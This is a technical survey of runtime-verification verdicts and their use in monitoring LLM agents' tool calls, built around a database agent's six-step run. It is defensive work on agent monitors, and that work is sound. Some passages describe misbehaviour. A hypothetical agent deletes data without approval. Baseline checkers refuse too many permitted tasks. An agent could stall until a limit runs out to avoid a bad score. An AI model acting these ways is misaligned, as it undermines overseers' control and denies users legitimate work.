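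Unlike a minimum number of steps, a deadline changes the requirement. Wickström's 2026 article announces Bombadil, the successor to Quickstrom that he is developing at the software-testing company Antithesis. Its example requires every error message to disappear within five seconds. If a message stays longer, nothing later can repair the violation, so the verdict is definitive. The requirement is a safety property in Manna and Pnueli's sense because it begins with "always" and contains a time limit, although Antithesis' *Specification language* presents it as a guarantee property.

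Deadlines suit runs that end when a user stops them. According to Antithesis' *bombadil manual*, a test runs until the user shuts it down, and the tool logs violations along the way. With a five-second deadline, if the user stops the test three seconds after an error message appears, that message is undecided, but every message more than five seconds old already has a definitive result. Measuring in seconds also means that the deadline doesn't depend on when Bombadil records a state. However, a deadline is stricter than "eventually". An application that removes its messages after six seconds fails, although it would satisfy "eventually".

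### Explaining a failed verdict

Given only a verdict of "presumably false", the user has to work out what the tool was waiting for, and since when. *Computer Says No* (Wickström, 2025) addresses this with Picostrom, a small version of Quickstrom's checker that produces error messages. Picostrom first moves all negations down to the atomic propositions, so that no later negation can turn a true part into a failure. During evaluation, it attaches a tree to every false result, containing only the parts of the formula that made it false and the relevant states. It then turns this tree into an English sentence.

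Definitive and presumptive failures are explained differently. If A must always be less than 3, the message for a violation begins "Definitely false" and ends with the evidence, "A=3 in state 3". If B = 3 and C = 4 must eventually hold together but have not yet done so, no single state shows the failure, so the message begins "Probably false" and ends "it was not observed starting at state 0". For a requirement of the form "if … then", the message can include the condition that triggered it, which for P3 would be the opening of the connection.

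Picostrom gives a "probably" verdict when it has examined the required number of states and the awaited event has not occurred. It does not calculate a probability. The sample message includes the state where the wait began but not the number of states examined, and a user needs both to judge whether the tool waited long enough. Wickström also sketches a diagram that shows the tool giving up after some time, which would supply the missing number. He reports no trial with users.

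Picostrom may stop only when no required next remains, and the outcome is then either "probably true" or "probably false". It has no message for a run that someone else cut short. However, its evaluator keeps the unfinished part of the formula and the state where each wait began, so a tool could use the same method to report which obligations were still open and for how long.

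## Verdicts that use a model of the system, 2012 to 2026

After step 5 of the database agent's run, a connection is still open, so RV-LTL gives P3 the verdict ⊥p. If an engineer knows that the agent's program always runs a clean-up routine after filing a report, the connection is certain to close and the verdict need not be presumptive. Since 2012, researchers have built monitors that use such knowledge. These monitors can settle requirements that LTL3 leaves undecided for ever, but only if the model of the system is right.

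### Only the continuations the system can produce

LTL3 bases its verdict on every infinite continuation of a prefix, including many that the system could never produce. Leucker (2012), in *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, proposed a predictive semantics that uses only the continuations a model of the system allows. The model must be an over-approximation, meaning it allows every run of the real program and perhaps others. The verdict is ⊤ if all the allowed continuations satisfy the formula, ⊥ if all violate it, and ? otherwise.

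If the model allows every trace, the verdicts are the same as in LTL3. If it allows exactly the program's runs, the verdict before the first step is ⊤ only if every run satisfies the formula, so the monitor has to solve the full model-checking problem before it starts. A coarser model takes less computation but gives a conclusive verdict for fewer prefixes. The monitor's size is exponential in the size of the model and doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

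If the agent in the model closes every connection within three steps, P3 gets ⊤ before the run begins and keeps it, whereas LTL3 outputs ? throughout. The time limit is necessary because Leucker's models are finite automata in which every infinite path counts as a run. If a model with n states allows a wait of more than n steps, it must repeat a state during the wait, so it also allows an endless wait.

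Monitoring adds more when the outcome depends on what the agent does. The three models below allow anything until the agent files a report and differ only in what can happen afterward.

| What the model allows after the report | P3 after steps 0 to 4 | P3 after step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | ? | ? |
| A close within two steps, and no further opens | ? | ⊤ |
| No further opens or closes | ? | ⊥ |

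The same six states get opposite verdicts under the second and third models, so a correct verdict depends on choosing the right model. A model that leaves out something the agent can do may produce a wrong ⊤ or ⊥, while one that allows things the agent can't do only produces more ? verdicts.

The 2012 definition also fails once a run leaves the model. No allowed continuations remain, so all of them trivially satisfy the formula and all of them trivially violate it. Leucker added a fourth verdict for this case in later slides.

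Another predictive semantics from 2012 uses static analysis of the program to find a finite sequence of inputs that must come next. The monitor then outputs the LTL3 verdict on the prefix extended by that sequence. This can produce a verdict earlier, but not for P3, which is undecided after every finite prefix.

### True or false under an assumption

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, included the possibility of a wrong model in the verdict domain. Their assumption K can be a detailed model of the system or a single constraint. The monitor may see only some of the propositions, so several runs of K can match what it has observed. It has four verdicts:

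- **⊤a, true under the assumption:** at least one run of K matches the observations, and all matching runs satisfy the formula.
- **⊥a, false under the assumption:** at least one run matches, and all matching runs violate the formula.
- **?, inconclusive:** some matching runs satisfy the formula and others violate it.
- **×, out of model:** no run of K matches.

The monitor keeps two sets of states, one for matching runs that will satisfy the formula and one for matching runs that will violate it. Each observation updates both sets and removes the states that no longer fit. If only the "violate" set is empty, the verdict is ⊤a, and if only the "satisfy" set is empty, it is ⊥a. If both are empty, the verdict is ×. The tool NuRV, an extension of the model checker nuXmv, implements this method.

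RV-LTL also has four verdicts, but they divide the prefixes differently.

| Verdict | Basis | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤p or ⊥p | The FLTL value if the run ended now | An ordinary next step |
| ⊤a or ⊥a | All runs of the model that match the observations | Only a step that the model rules out |
| × | No run of the model matches | Nothing |

Cimatti and colleagues order the verdicts by information, with ? below ⊤a and ⊥a, and × above both. A verdict can only move up this order as the run continues. Because the order does not rank verdicts by truth, its meet does not work as "and". For example, the meet of ⊤a and ⊥a is ?, whereas "and" would give ⊥a.

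The verdict × concerns the model, not the requirement. Suppose K requires a close within three steps of each open, and the agent has not closed its second connection by step 7. The verdict on P3 changes from ⊤a to ×, even though a close at step 8 could still satisfy P3. If K instead rules out a close once a connection has stayed open for three steps, the same observation gives ⊥a. Under this second assumption, any violation of P3 shows up after finitely many steps, so P3 is safe relative to the assumption. Henzinger and Saraç proved in *Monitorability Under Assumptions* (2020) that Boolean combinations of properties that are safe or co-safe relative to an assumption are monitorable under it.

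Some wrong assumptions never lead to ×. Unlike Leucker's models, K can include fairness conditions, so it can require a close after every open without setting a time limit. P3 then gets ⊤a at every step, even if the agent violates P3 by never closing its second connection, because no finite prefix of that run contradicts K. On that run, RV-LTL would output ⊥p from step 4 on.

The monitors also accept a reset signal, which moves the point from which they evaluate the formula but keeps the information from earlier observations. For example, suppose a monitor checks G ¬del under the assumption that the agent deletes data at most once. A deletion at step 2 gives ⊥a. After a reset at step 3, the verdict is ⊤a, because the assumption rules out another deletion. A monitor restarted from scratch would have no record of the first deletion and would output ?. If the reset monitor observes a second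 deletion, it outputs ×. The paper suggests at one point that a reset can end ×, but under its own definition × is permanent, because a reset does not erase the observations that contradict K.

Cimatti and colleagues tested 55 common specification patterns under the assumption that an event s occurs in at most two separate stretches. Eight patterns that could otherwise never get a definitive verdict could get one under this assumption. One of them was G(p → F s), which has the same form as P3, because any further p is a violation once both stretches are over. For fifteen patterns, some verdicts came earlier. The team generated all the random test traces under the assumption, so the experiment does not show what happens when the assumption is wrong.

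In a less artificial example, a monitor uses a physical model to refute a request-and-response requirement. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) considers the requirement that whenever someone switches on a water heater, the water eventually reaches 100 degrees. The monitor observes the switch and the temperature but not the heater's faults. In the model, a working heater that is on never lets the water cool, and faults are permanent. After readings of 0, 20 and 10 degrees, the monitor can therefore infer a fault and output ⊥a. Without the model, it would output ? forever. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to continuous time.

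### Uncertain observations

Two ordinary LTL3 monitors can replace these special monitors, but only if the assumption K is an LTL formula and the monitors observe every proposition. The first monitors K → φ and outputs ⊤ once all the continuations that K allows satisfy φ. It can hardly ever output ⊥, because any continuation that breaks K makes the implication true. The second monitors K ∧ φ and outputs ⊥ once all the continuations that K allows violate φ. It can hardly ever output ⊤, because any continuation that breaks K makes the conjunction false. Together they give all four verdicts, with × when the first outputs ⊤ and the second ⊥.

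If some observations are missing, the monitor has to use the assumption to infer what may have happened. *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues, 2022) represents an uncertain observation as a set of possible states and tracks them all at once. Its monitors are "recurrent", meaning they check at each step whether the property holds at that step, so they can recover after a violation. The output is an interval (n, m), where n is the smallest number of steps until the property next holds and m is the largest. If m is ∞, the property may never hold again.

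In their example, it is unknown whether p held at the first step. At the second step the monitor observes p without q and outputs (0, ∞), meaning that the property may hold now or may never hold. They then add the assumption that q holds at the step after every p. Since q is absent at the second step, p cannot have held at the first, and the interval shrinks to (0, 0), meaning that the property holds now. If the assumption is violated, the monitor gives a separate output.

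A finite m is a guarantee if the assumption holds, whereas the counting semantics extrapolates from earlier waits. The method works best for formulas about the past and a fixed number of future steps. Recurrent monitoring of arbitrary LTL formulas, including P3, can need memory that grows with the trace.

### Predictive Varanus

*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, September 2026) combines two monitors for robots. Both use the same model, written in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a language for describing which events a system can perform and in what order. The first monitor outputs "rej" as soon as the robot performs an event that the model excludes. If the run still fits the model, the second outputs ⊤, ⊥ or ?, depending on the continuations the model allows. Formally, "rej" is the same as ×, but here the model describes correct behaviour, so a mismatch counts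 as an error by the robot.

Ferrando and colleagues merge "possibly true" and "possibly false" into a single verdict, ?, on the grounds that the first monitor already rejects invalid prefixes. This explains why the second monitor needs no "out of model" verdict, but not why it should stop dividing the undecided prefixes, since a run can follow the model and still have an obligation outstanding. They list a five-valued version as future work.

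The case study is a rover that inspects five waypoints in a nuclear store and must abort its mission if it measures high radiation. Merging the verdicts loses little information here, because two of the three requirements, completing the mission and visiting every waypoint, have the "eventually" form, so RV-LTL would give them ⊥p whenever they were undecided. The third requires an abort after high radiation, and separate verdicts would show whether an abort was due.

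After a high radiation reading, the monitor reported two events before the abort that the rover could no longer complete its mission. The largest reported gain was eight events, for the requirement to visit every waypoint, but Ferrando and colleagues measured it against the end of the mission. An ordinary LTL3 monitor would also output ⊤ once the rover had moved to its last waypoint, so this gain does not come from the model.

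Monitoring the rover took about 1.8 milliseconds per event. In a stress test with densely connected models, the time per event rose from 0.3 milliseconds with 10 states to about 700 milliseconds with 200 states, after more than six minutes of preparation.

### A prediction with a confidence score

All these methods need someone to supply the model. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, instead builds one from the run itself. Fischer assumes the system is a finite Markov chain, which moves at random between finitely many states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The monitor is not given the chain or its size, but it observes each state in full and is given a lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition.

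The monitor pairs each system state with the state of a deterministic automaton for the formula. After each step, it finds its verdict as follows:

1. If the LTL3 verdict is true or false, the monitor outputs the same verdict.
2. Otherwise, if the latest pair is new, the verdict is ?.
3. Otherwise, the monitor draws a graph of all the pairs and transitions seen so far. It finds the final component, which is the group of pairs that can all reach one another and from which the graph has no way out.
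4. The verdict is true if a run that visits every pair in this component infinitely often satisfies the formula, and false if it does not.

The observed graph, with probabilities proportional to how often each transition occurred, is the Markov chain most likely to have produced the trace. Fischer proved that a run of this chain continuing the trace satisfies the formula with probability 0 or 1, so the monitor never has to round an intermediate probability.

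As an example, we can treat the six propositions as the database agent's complete state. For P3, the automaton only has to store whether a close was due before the current step.

| After step | Latest pair | Seen before? | Verdict on P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {open}, nothing due | No | ? |
| 1 | {ok, pass}, close due | No | ? |
| 2 | {del}, close due | No | ? |
| 3 | {close, pass}, close due | No | ? |
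| 4 | {open}, nothing due | Yes, at step 0 | True |
| 5 | {report, pass}, close due | No | ? |

At step 4, the trace has completed a cycle that contains a close, so the monitor predicts that the agent will keep closing its connections. RV-LTL outputs ⊥p at this step.

One cycle is weak evidence, and the confidence score reflects this. Let m be the smallest number of times that the run has left any pair in the final component. The score is

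(1/(1 − p_min))^m.

The prediction can fail only if the real chain has an exit from the component that the monitor has not yet seen. The run has left every pair in the component at least m times without taking such an exit, which would happen with probability at most (1 − p_min)^m if one existed. The score is therefore a likelihood ratio. A score of 100 means that the trace is at least 100 times as likely under the best-fitting chain as under any chain in which the prediction could fail. It does not mean that the prediction is right 99% of the time.

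If p_min is 0.1, the score at step 4 is only 1.11. To reach a score of 100, the run must leave every pair in the component at least 44 times, or 459 times if p_min is 0.01. Without a positive p_min, the score would always be 1, because an unseen exit could be arbitrarily unlikely.

Fischer proved that, with probability one, the verdict is eventually correct and stays correct, and the score grows without limit. In a small experiment with a fixed total number of steps, he estimated how often a random system met a requirement. Running each test until its score reached 100 gave accurate estimates much sooner than giving all tests the same length, provided the final component was small. With large components, this advantage disappeared because each test had to visit every state many times.

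### Why probability one is possible

No monitor can settle on the right verdict for P3 on every run, but Fischer's guarantee allows exceptions with total probability zero. Suppose an agent opens a connection, waits, closes it, opens another, then waits forever. The observed graph still contains the earlier route from waiting to closing, so the monitor keeps outputting "true" even though the run violates P3.

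In a Markov chain, a waiting agent that can close its connection does so with probability at least p_min at each step. The chance that it waits k more steps is at most (1 − p_min)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so the misleading run is possible but has probability zero. The score also stays at its lowest value during that run, because the agent has left the closing state only once, so a score that stays low during a long run is a warning.

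The guarantee fails if the monitor cannot observe the whole state. An agent that has crashed may look exactly like one that is waiting. If crashes have a positive probability, there can be a positive probability that the monitor wrongly outputs "true" for ever. Fischer leaves partly observed and infinite systems to future work. A wrong p_min is less serious. If p_min is too high, the scores are too high, but the verdicts do not depend on p_min and still become correct.

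### When nobody has a model

For an agent controlled by a learned model, nobody can write down all the possible runs, and the agent's next action may depend on everything it has done so far. If the state includes this history, no state repeats, and Fischer's monitor outputs ? at every step unless the formula is already settled. If the state leaves the history out, the Markov assumption may be false. The assumption-based monitors still work without an assumption, but give only the LTL3 verdicts.

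Engineers can also learn a model from recorded runs. In a University of Waterloo dissertation, Babaee proposed a framework for random systems that uses statistical learning and checks finite extensions of the current run. The predictions depend on whether the recorded runs resemble the current one.

There may still be a reliable assumption about the agent's surroundings. If the software that runs the agent accepts no further actions after a report, the third model in the first table applies whatever the agent would have done next. P3 then becomes false at step 5, because the agent has filed its report with a connection open.

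## Judging an AI agent's run that may be stopped at any step, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a program such as a database query. Software placed between the model and its tools can check each call against rules before it runs. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant language for writing these rules. Yet AgentSpec, Agent-C, AgentLTL, TRAC and ContrAgent, five monitors from 2025 and 2026, do not output "presumably true" or "presumably false". They are mainly designed to block forbidden calls. Knowing when a violation is definitive is enough for that, but not for deciding when to stop an agent.

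### What current agent monitors output

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has the simplest rules. Each rule names a triggering event, some conditions and a response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, make the model re-examine its plan or run a fixed action. The conditions are either true or false, and there is no temporal verdict. In tests with an agent that controls a robotic arm, no hazardous instruction succeeded under the rules, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One possible trigger is the agent finishing its task, so an engineer could write a rule that closes any connection still open at that point, but the rule would not run if an operator killed the process.

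Agent-C, from Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has temporal rules such as "before a deletion, an approval" and "after an open, a close". It treats every run as finite and makes two checks:

1. Before each tool call, a solver looks for some way to complete the run that satisfies all the rules. If there is none, the model has to generate a different call.
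2. When the model tries to finish, the solver checks whether the run satisfies the rules if it ends there. The output is "End_safe" if it does and "End_error" if it does not.

The first check separates ⊥ from the other three RV-LTL verdicts, and the second separates ⊥p from ⊤p and ⊤. Agent-C could therefore detect an unfinished duty at any step, but it does the second check only at the end. "End_error" ends the run without making the agent finish its duties, so the proof that Agent-C's runs comply covers only those that end in "End_safe".

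Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer-service tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, the figures rose from 83.7% to 100% and from 66.1% to 70.6%.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also uses finite traces. Its rules can refer to data, as in "every file the agent reads is eventually written back". During the run, AgentLTL blocks a call only if the call would definitively violate a rule. It waits until the run is over to judge rules about what must eventually happen. It then gives the run a score between 0 and 1, the weight of the satisfied rules divided by the weight of all the rules.

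Two ways of enforcing the rules were tested on seven models. The milder method blocks a bad call with a warning but lets the agent repeat it. This improved compliance for five models. The stricter method ends the run after three violations of the same rule. For four models, it gave worse results than either the milder method or no enforcement, because an agent cannot recover once its run has ended.

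*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC, the only one of the five that uses infinite traces. It adopts LTL3, with the verdicts named "Satisfied", "Violated" and "Not violated or satisfied yet". A language model labels which propositions hold at each step, and formula progression handles the temporal reasoning. In this setup, small models detected violations as well as or better than much larger models that judged whole logs by themselves. An extended version samples the agent's possible next outputs. If a violation looks likely, it can add a reminder to the prompt, request another output or switch to a safer model.

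The paper's leading example is the rule that an agent must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. This rule has the same form as P3, so under LTL3 the verdict can never be "Violated". Even in an audit of a finished log that contains an unpaid invoice, the verdict is still "Not violated or satisfied yet".

ContrAgent comes closest to using presumptive verdicts. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write each rule as a contract, with an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee the agent must meet. Both are LTLf formulas, and both get one of the four finite-trace verdicts. ContrAgent then reduces these to three values for the contract:

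- **IDLE:** the assumption is permanently violated, so the contract no longer applies.
- **FAIL:** the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not.
- **ACTIVE:** neither is permanently violated.

ACTIVE covers both a guarantee that the agent has met and one that is still waiting for an action. ContrAgent distinguishes them at the end of the session, when it lists the unmet guarantees and prompts the agent to complete them. Any that remain unmet become FAIL.

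Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service procedures in seven domains. Agents with no rules completed 91% of the permitted tasks, and only 32% of the forbidden tasks were correctly blocked. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90% and 98%. Putting the rules in the prompt gave 64% and 94%, and having a second language model check every call gave 24% and 98%. Both methods completed fewer permitted tasks because they refused too many of them. ContrAgent blocked forbidden actions well in these tests, but the scores do not measure how often its reminders lead an agent to finish its duties.

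The monitors differ most clearly on P3, which requires the agent to close every connection it opens.

| Monitor | While a connection is open | If the agent finishes with it open |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | No temporal verdict | A custom rule can detect it |
| Agent-C | Calls remain permitted | End_error |
| AgentLTL | Not checked yet | Violated |
| TRAC | Not violated or satisfied yet | Not violated or satisfied yet |
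| ContrAgent | ACTIVE | A reminder, then FAIL |

Many agent rules don't have this problem because they concern only the past. For example, "Every deletion has an earlier approval" is true or false at each step, whatever happens next. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which checks conversations with a language model against such rules. *PrefixGuard* (2026) uses only safety properties and raises an alert when a violation becomes definitive. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) uses four verdicts, however: "True", "Currently True", "Currently False" and "False".

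### Three meanings of ⊥p

An engineer who combines these tools has to check what their symbols mean. In RV-LTL, ⊥p means "presumably false", but Xiao and colleagues use it for "permanently violated" and write ⊥c for "currently violated". An agent with an open connection would get ⊥p on P3 in RV-LTL's notation and ⊥c in theirs. Software that treats RV-LTL's ⊥p as a permanent violation would block the agent when it needs another step to close the connection. The engineer also has to check what "RV-LTL" refers to, because Winkler and colleagues use the name for the finite-trace verdicts.

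*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the presumptive verdicts a third meaning. Its monitor checks agents that plan medical evacuations and military supply movements. It uses RV-LTL's four symbols, but ⊤p and ⊥p mean that a verdict depends on a fallible judgement about content, such as whether a cargo description mentions ammunition. In the tests, this judgement came from a fixed list of keywords. All the rules concern the past or the present, so later steps never change a verdict.

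An operator can set this monitor to refuse only actions that get ⊥, or also those that get ⊥p. Under the stricter setting, all nine attacks failed in each of the two military scenarios, and the monitor refused no harmless action. The same setting would be unworkable with RV-LTL's ⊥p. It would refuse the database agent's first action, because opening a connection immediately makes P3 "presumably false".

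Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that rules about the future would need two indications, one for whether later steps could change the verdict and one for how reliable the evidence is. Most agent monitors could use both. P1 gets ⊤ at step 1 because a human gives approval, and no later step can change that verdict. But the verdict is wrong if a language model mislabelled an ambiguous message as approval. This is why TRAC's proof of correctness assumes perfect labels. The trace may also lack the necessary information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tested temporal rules on recorded attacks, found that the value of monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

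### The database agent's run, stopped at each step

The next table gives the verdicts if someone stops the database agent after any of its six steps. It adds a fifth requirement, "the last action is a report", written F(report ∧ ¬X true). A verdict has a reason in brackets if it disagrees with the four-valued LTLf verdict in the final column or leaves open whether the run meets the requirement if it stops now. FLTL has no brackets because it is always right about whether a run that stops now meets the requirement.

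| Requirement | Stop after step | FLTL | LTL3 | RV-LTL | Four-valued LTLf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: no deletion before approval | 0 | True | ? (an unapproved deletion could still come) | ⊤p | Temp. satisfied |
| P1 | 1 to 5 | True | ⊤ | ⊤ | Perm. satisfied |
| P2: eventually a report | 0 to 4 | False | ? (a report could still come) | ⊥p | Temp. violated |
| P2 | 5 | True | ⊤ | ⊤ | Perm. satisfied |
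| P3: every open has a later close | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 | False | ? (no prefix settles P3) | ⊥p | Temp. violated |
| P3 | 3 | True | ? (no prefix settles P3) | ⊤p | Temp. satisfied |
| P4: from some point on the tests pass | 0, 2, 4 | False | ? (no prefix settles P4) | ⊥p | Temp. violated |
| P4 | 1, 3, 5 | True | ? (no prefix settles P4) | ⊤p | Temp. satisfied |
| The last action is a report | 0 to 4 | False | ⊥ (an infinite run has no last action) | ⊥ (an infinite run has no last action) | Temp. violated |
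| The last action is a report | 5 | True | ⊥ (an infinite run has no last action) | ⊥ (an infinite run has no last action) | Temp. satisfied |

Either RV-LTL or four-valued LTLf would work for an agent with only requirements P1 to P4. If the agent also had the fifth requirement, a tool that halts it whenever RV-LTL outputs ⊥ would halt it before its first action.

Stopping this run at any step would leave at least one requirement unmet. After step 3, the agent has closed its connection but not filed a report, and after step 5, it has filed a report but left a connection open. If it closed the connection at step 6 and the tests passed, stopping there would satisfy P1 to P4 but not the fifth requirement, because the last action would be a close. To satisfy all five, the agent would have to file another report after that, or close the connection before or together with its first report.

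### Which verdicts each decision needs

Someone supervising an agent may use a verdict for five different decisions, and the most harmful mistake is different for each.

| Decision | Verdicts to distinguish | Costly error |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent | ⊥ from ⊥p | Making an unfinished duty a permanent violation |
| Let it take its next action | ⊥ from the other three | Allowing an irreversible violation |
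| Warn that stopping now leaves something undone | ⊥p from the other three | Missing an unfinished duty |
| Score a finished run | Met from not met | Leaving a broken requirement undecided |
| Score a run cut off by a limit | All four | Treating the cut-off as the agent's own choice |

#### Halting the agent

If the agent had deleted data at step 1 without approval, P1 would get ⊥, and nothing the agent did later could undo the violation. That verdict would be a reason to stop the run, because continuing would give an agent that had just ignored the approval rule more chances to delete data.

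After step 4 of the actual run, P3 gets ⊥p because the agent has just opened a connection. Stopping now would make the violation permanent, but the agent may close the connection at the next step if it continues, so this verdict is a reason not to stop yet. FLTL outputs "false" for both P1 and P3, so a tool that relied on it could not tell whether to stop or wait. LTL3 outputs "false" for P1, but its verdict on P3 gives no reason to wait.

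In the first case, the connection from step 0 would also be open, so killing the process immediately after the unapproved deletion would add a violation of P3 to the violation of P1. If the surrounding software can refuse individual calls, it could instead refuse all further deletions, let the agent close its connection and then end the run.

Experiments with agents also favour refusing or redirecting single actions where possible. In simulated missions, Kekatos and colleagues found that about four in five runs with a refused action still ended in compliance with the rules. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimated probability of staying safe instead of a logical verdict. When this probability fell too low in household tasks, prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. The strictest halting setting reduced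 unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but lowered task completion further. Halting is better when the possible harm is serious enough to outweigh the lost work.

A ⊥p verdict should not prevent an urgent stop. For example, an agent that alternates between two databases can get ⊥p at every step, so an operator who always waited for ⊤p could never stop it. A fixed grace period of a few steps avoids this, and the surrounding software can then close whatever is still open.

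#### Letting the agent take its next action

A monitor decides whether to allow a call by adding it to the trace and checking whether the verdict would be ⊥. A verdict of ⊥p is not a reason to refuse the call, since most tasks begin with something unfinished. P2 is "presumably false" until the agent files its report, so a monitor that refused on ⊥p would refuse every action before the report.

The verdict must also come early enough to act on. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ContrAgent's formula progression can report a violation later than the first bad prefix. This delay matters little in an audit, but a monitor meant to block a deletion may return ⊥ only after the deletion has happened.

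Checking each rule separately can also delay a verdict, as it did for the ticket booking. Suppose a second rule forbids the agent to close a connection after filing a report. When the agent proposes its report at step 5, a connection is still open. Filing the report breaks neither rule, because the agent could still satisfy P3 by closing the connection or the new rule by leaving it open. But after filing, it can no longer satisfy both. Agent-C checks all the rules together, so it would refuse the report, and the model could close the connection first. ContrAgent checks each contract separately during the run, so it would allow the report. At the end of the session, it would remind the agent to close the connection, then block it from doing so. ContrAgent's conflict check before the run would not find the problem, because an agent can satisfy both rules by closing its connection before it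 files the report.

#### Warning before a stop

An operator about to stop the agent needs to know what it has left unfinished. After step 4, a tool could turn RV-LTL's ⊥p on P3 into the warning "connection open since step 4". A tool could not base this warning on LTL3's "?", and one that used FLTL would also warn about violations that can't be repaired.

A missed warning is usually worse than an unnecessary one. An unnecessary warning may make the operator wait a few extra steps, which wastes some time and computing power, whereas a missed one can leave an unclosed connection or a half-finished payment that may need manual repair. The warning is less informative for P4, because it does not identify a particular action that the agent still has to take.

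ContrAgent gives a similar reminder, but it goes to the agent rather than the operator and comes when the session is already ending. Showing the same list of pending duties next to the stop button would let an operator choose a better moment to stop the run.

#### Scoring a finished run

If the agent itself decided to finish after step 5, a verdict of true or false is enough, and FLTL and LTLf both give the right verdicts. The agent has violated only P3, so with equal weights AgentLTL's scoring rule gives it 0.8. LTL3 would leave P3 and P4 undecided, and both LTL3 and RV-LTL would wrongly mark the fifth requirement as violated.

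A correct verdict does not measure how serious a violation is. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service runs by Claude 3.7 in three domains. Judged only by outcomes, the model succeeded in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of the tasks. When a run also had to satisfy every rule, the figure was 0% in all three domains. Of the runs with a successful outcome, 97% to 99% broke the same rule, which forbids messaging the user and calling a tool in the same turn. AgentLTL can give such a rule less weight, but someone has to choose the weights.

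#### Scoring a run cut off by a limit

A score is much harder to interpret if the agent did not choose when to stop. These scores come from applying the same equal weights after each step of the run.

| Cut off after step | Score if the run counts as finished | Permanently satisfied requirements | Undecided requirements | Possible final score if the run had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 0 to 1 |
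| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 to 1 |

The agent scores 0.6 with a limit of four steps, 0.2 with a limit of five and 0.8 with a limit of six. Its behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the scores differ only because of where the limit falls. The four-valued verdicts show that after step 4 the agent has permanently satisfied one requirement and permanently violated none, so its final score could still be anything from 0.2 to 1.

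The same problem may affect AgentLTL's results for the stricter form of enforcement. When a run is ended early, the agent cannot make the later calls that the procedure requires, and the score counts them as missing. Some of the fall in compliance may therefore result from ending the run early.

Cut-off runs can also look better than they should. An agent stopped after step 0 satisfies P1 only because it has not yet had time to delete anything. Counting ⊤p as full success would therefore favour agents with short runs. Leaving out all undecided requirements would let an agent avoid a bad score by stalling until its time ran out.

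An evaluator can avoid both errors by separately reporting definitive violations, unfinished duties and the reason the run ended. If the agent knew its limit and finishing in time was part of the task, the evaluator can fairly count a connection left open at the end as the agent's failure. The requirement should then include the limit, so that exceeding it becomes a definitive violation. If an operator stopped the agent without notice, the open connection shows only that the agent had not closed it yet.
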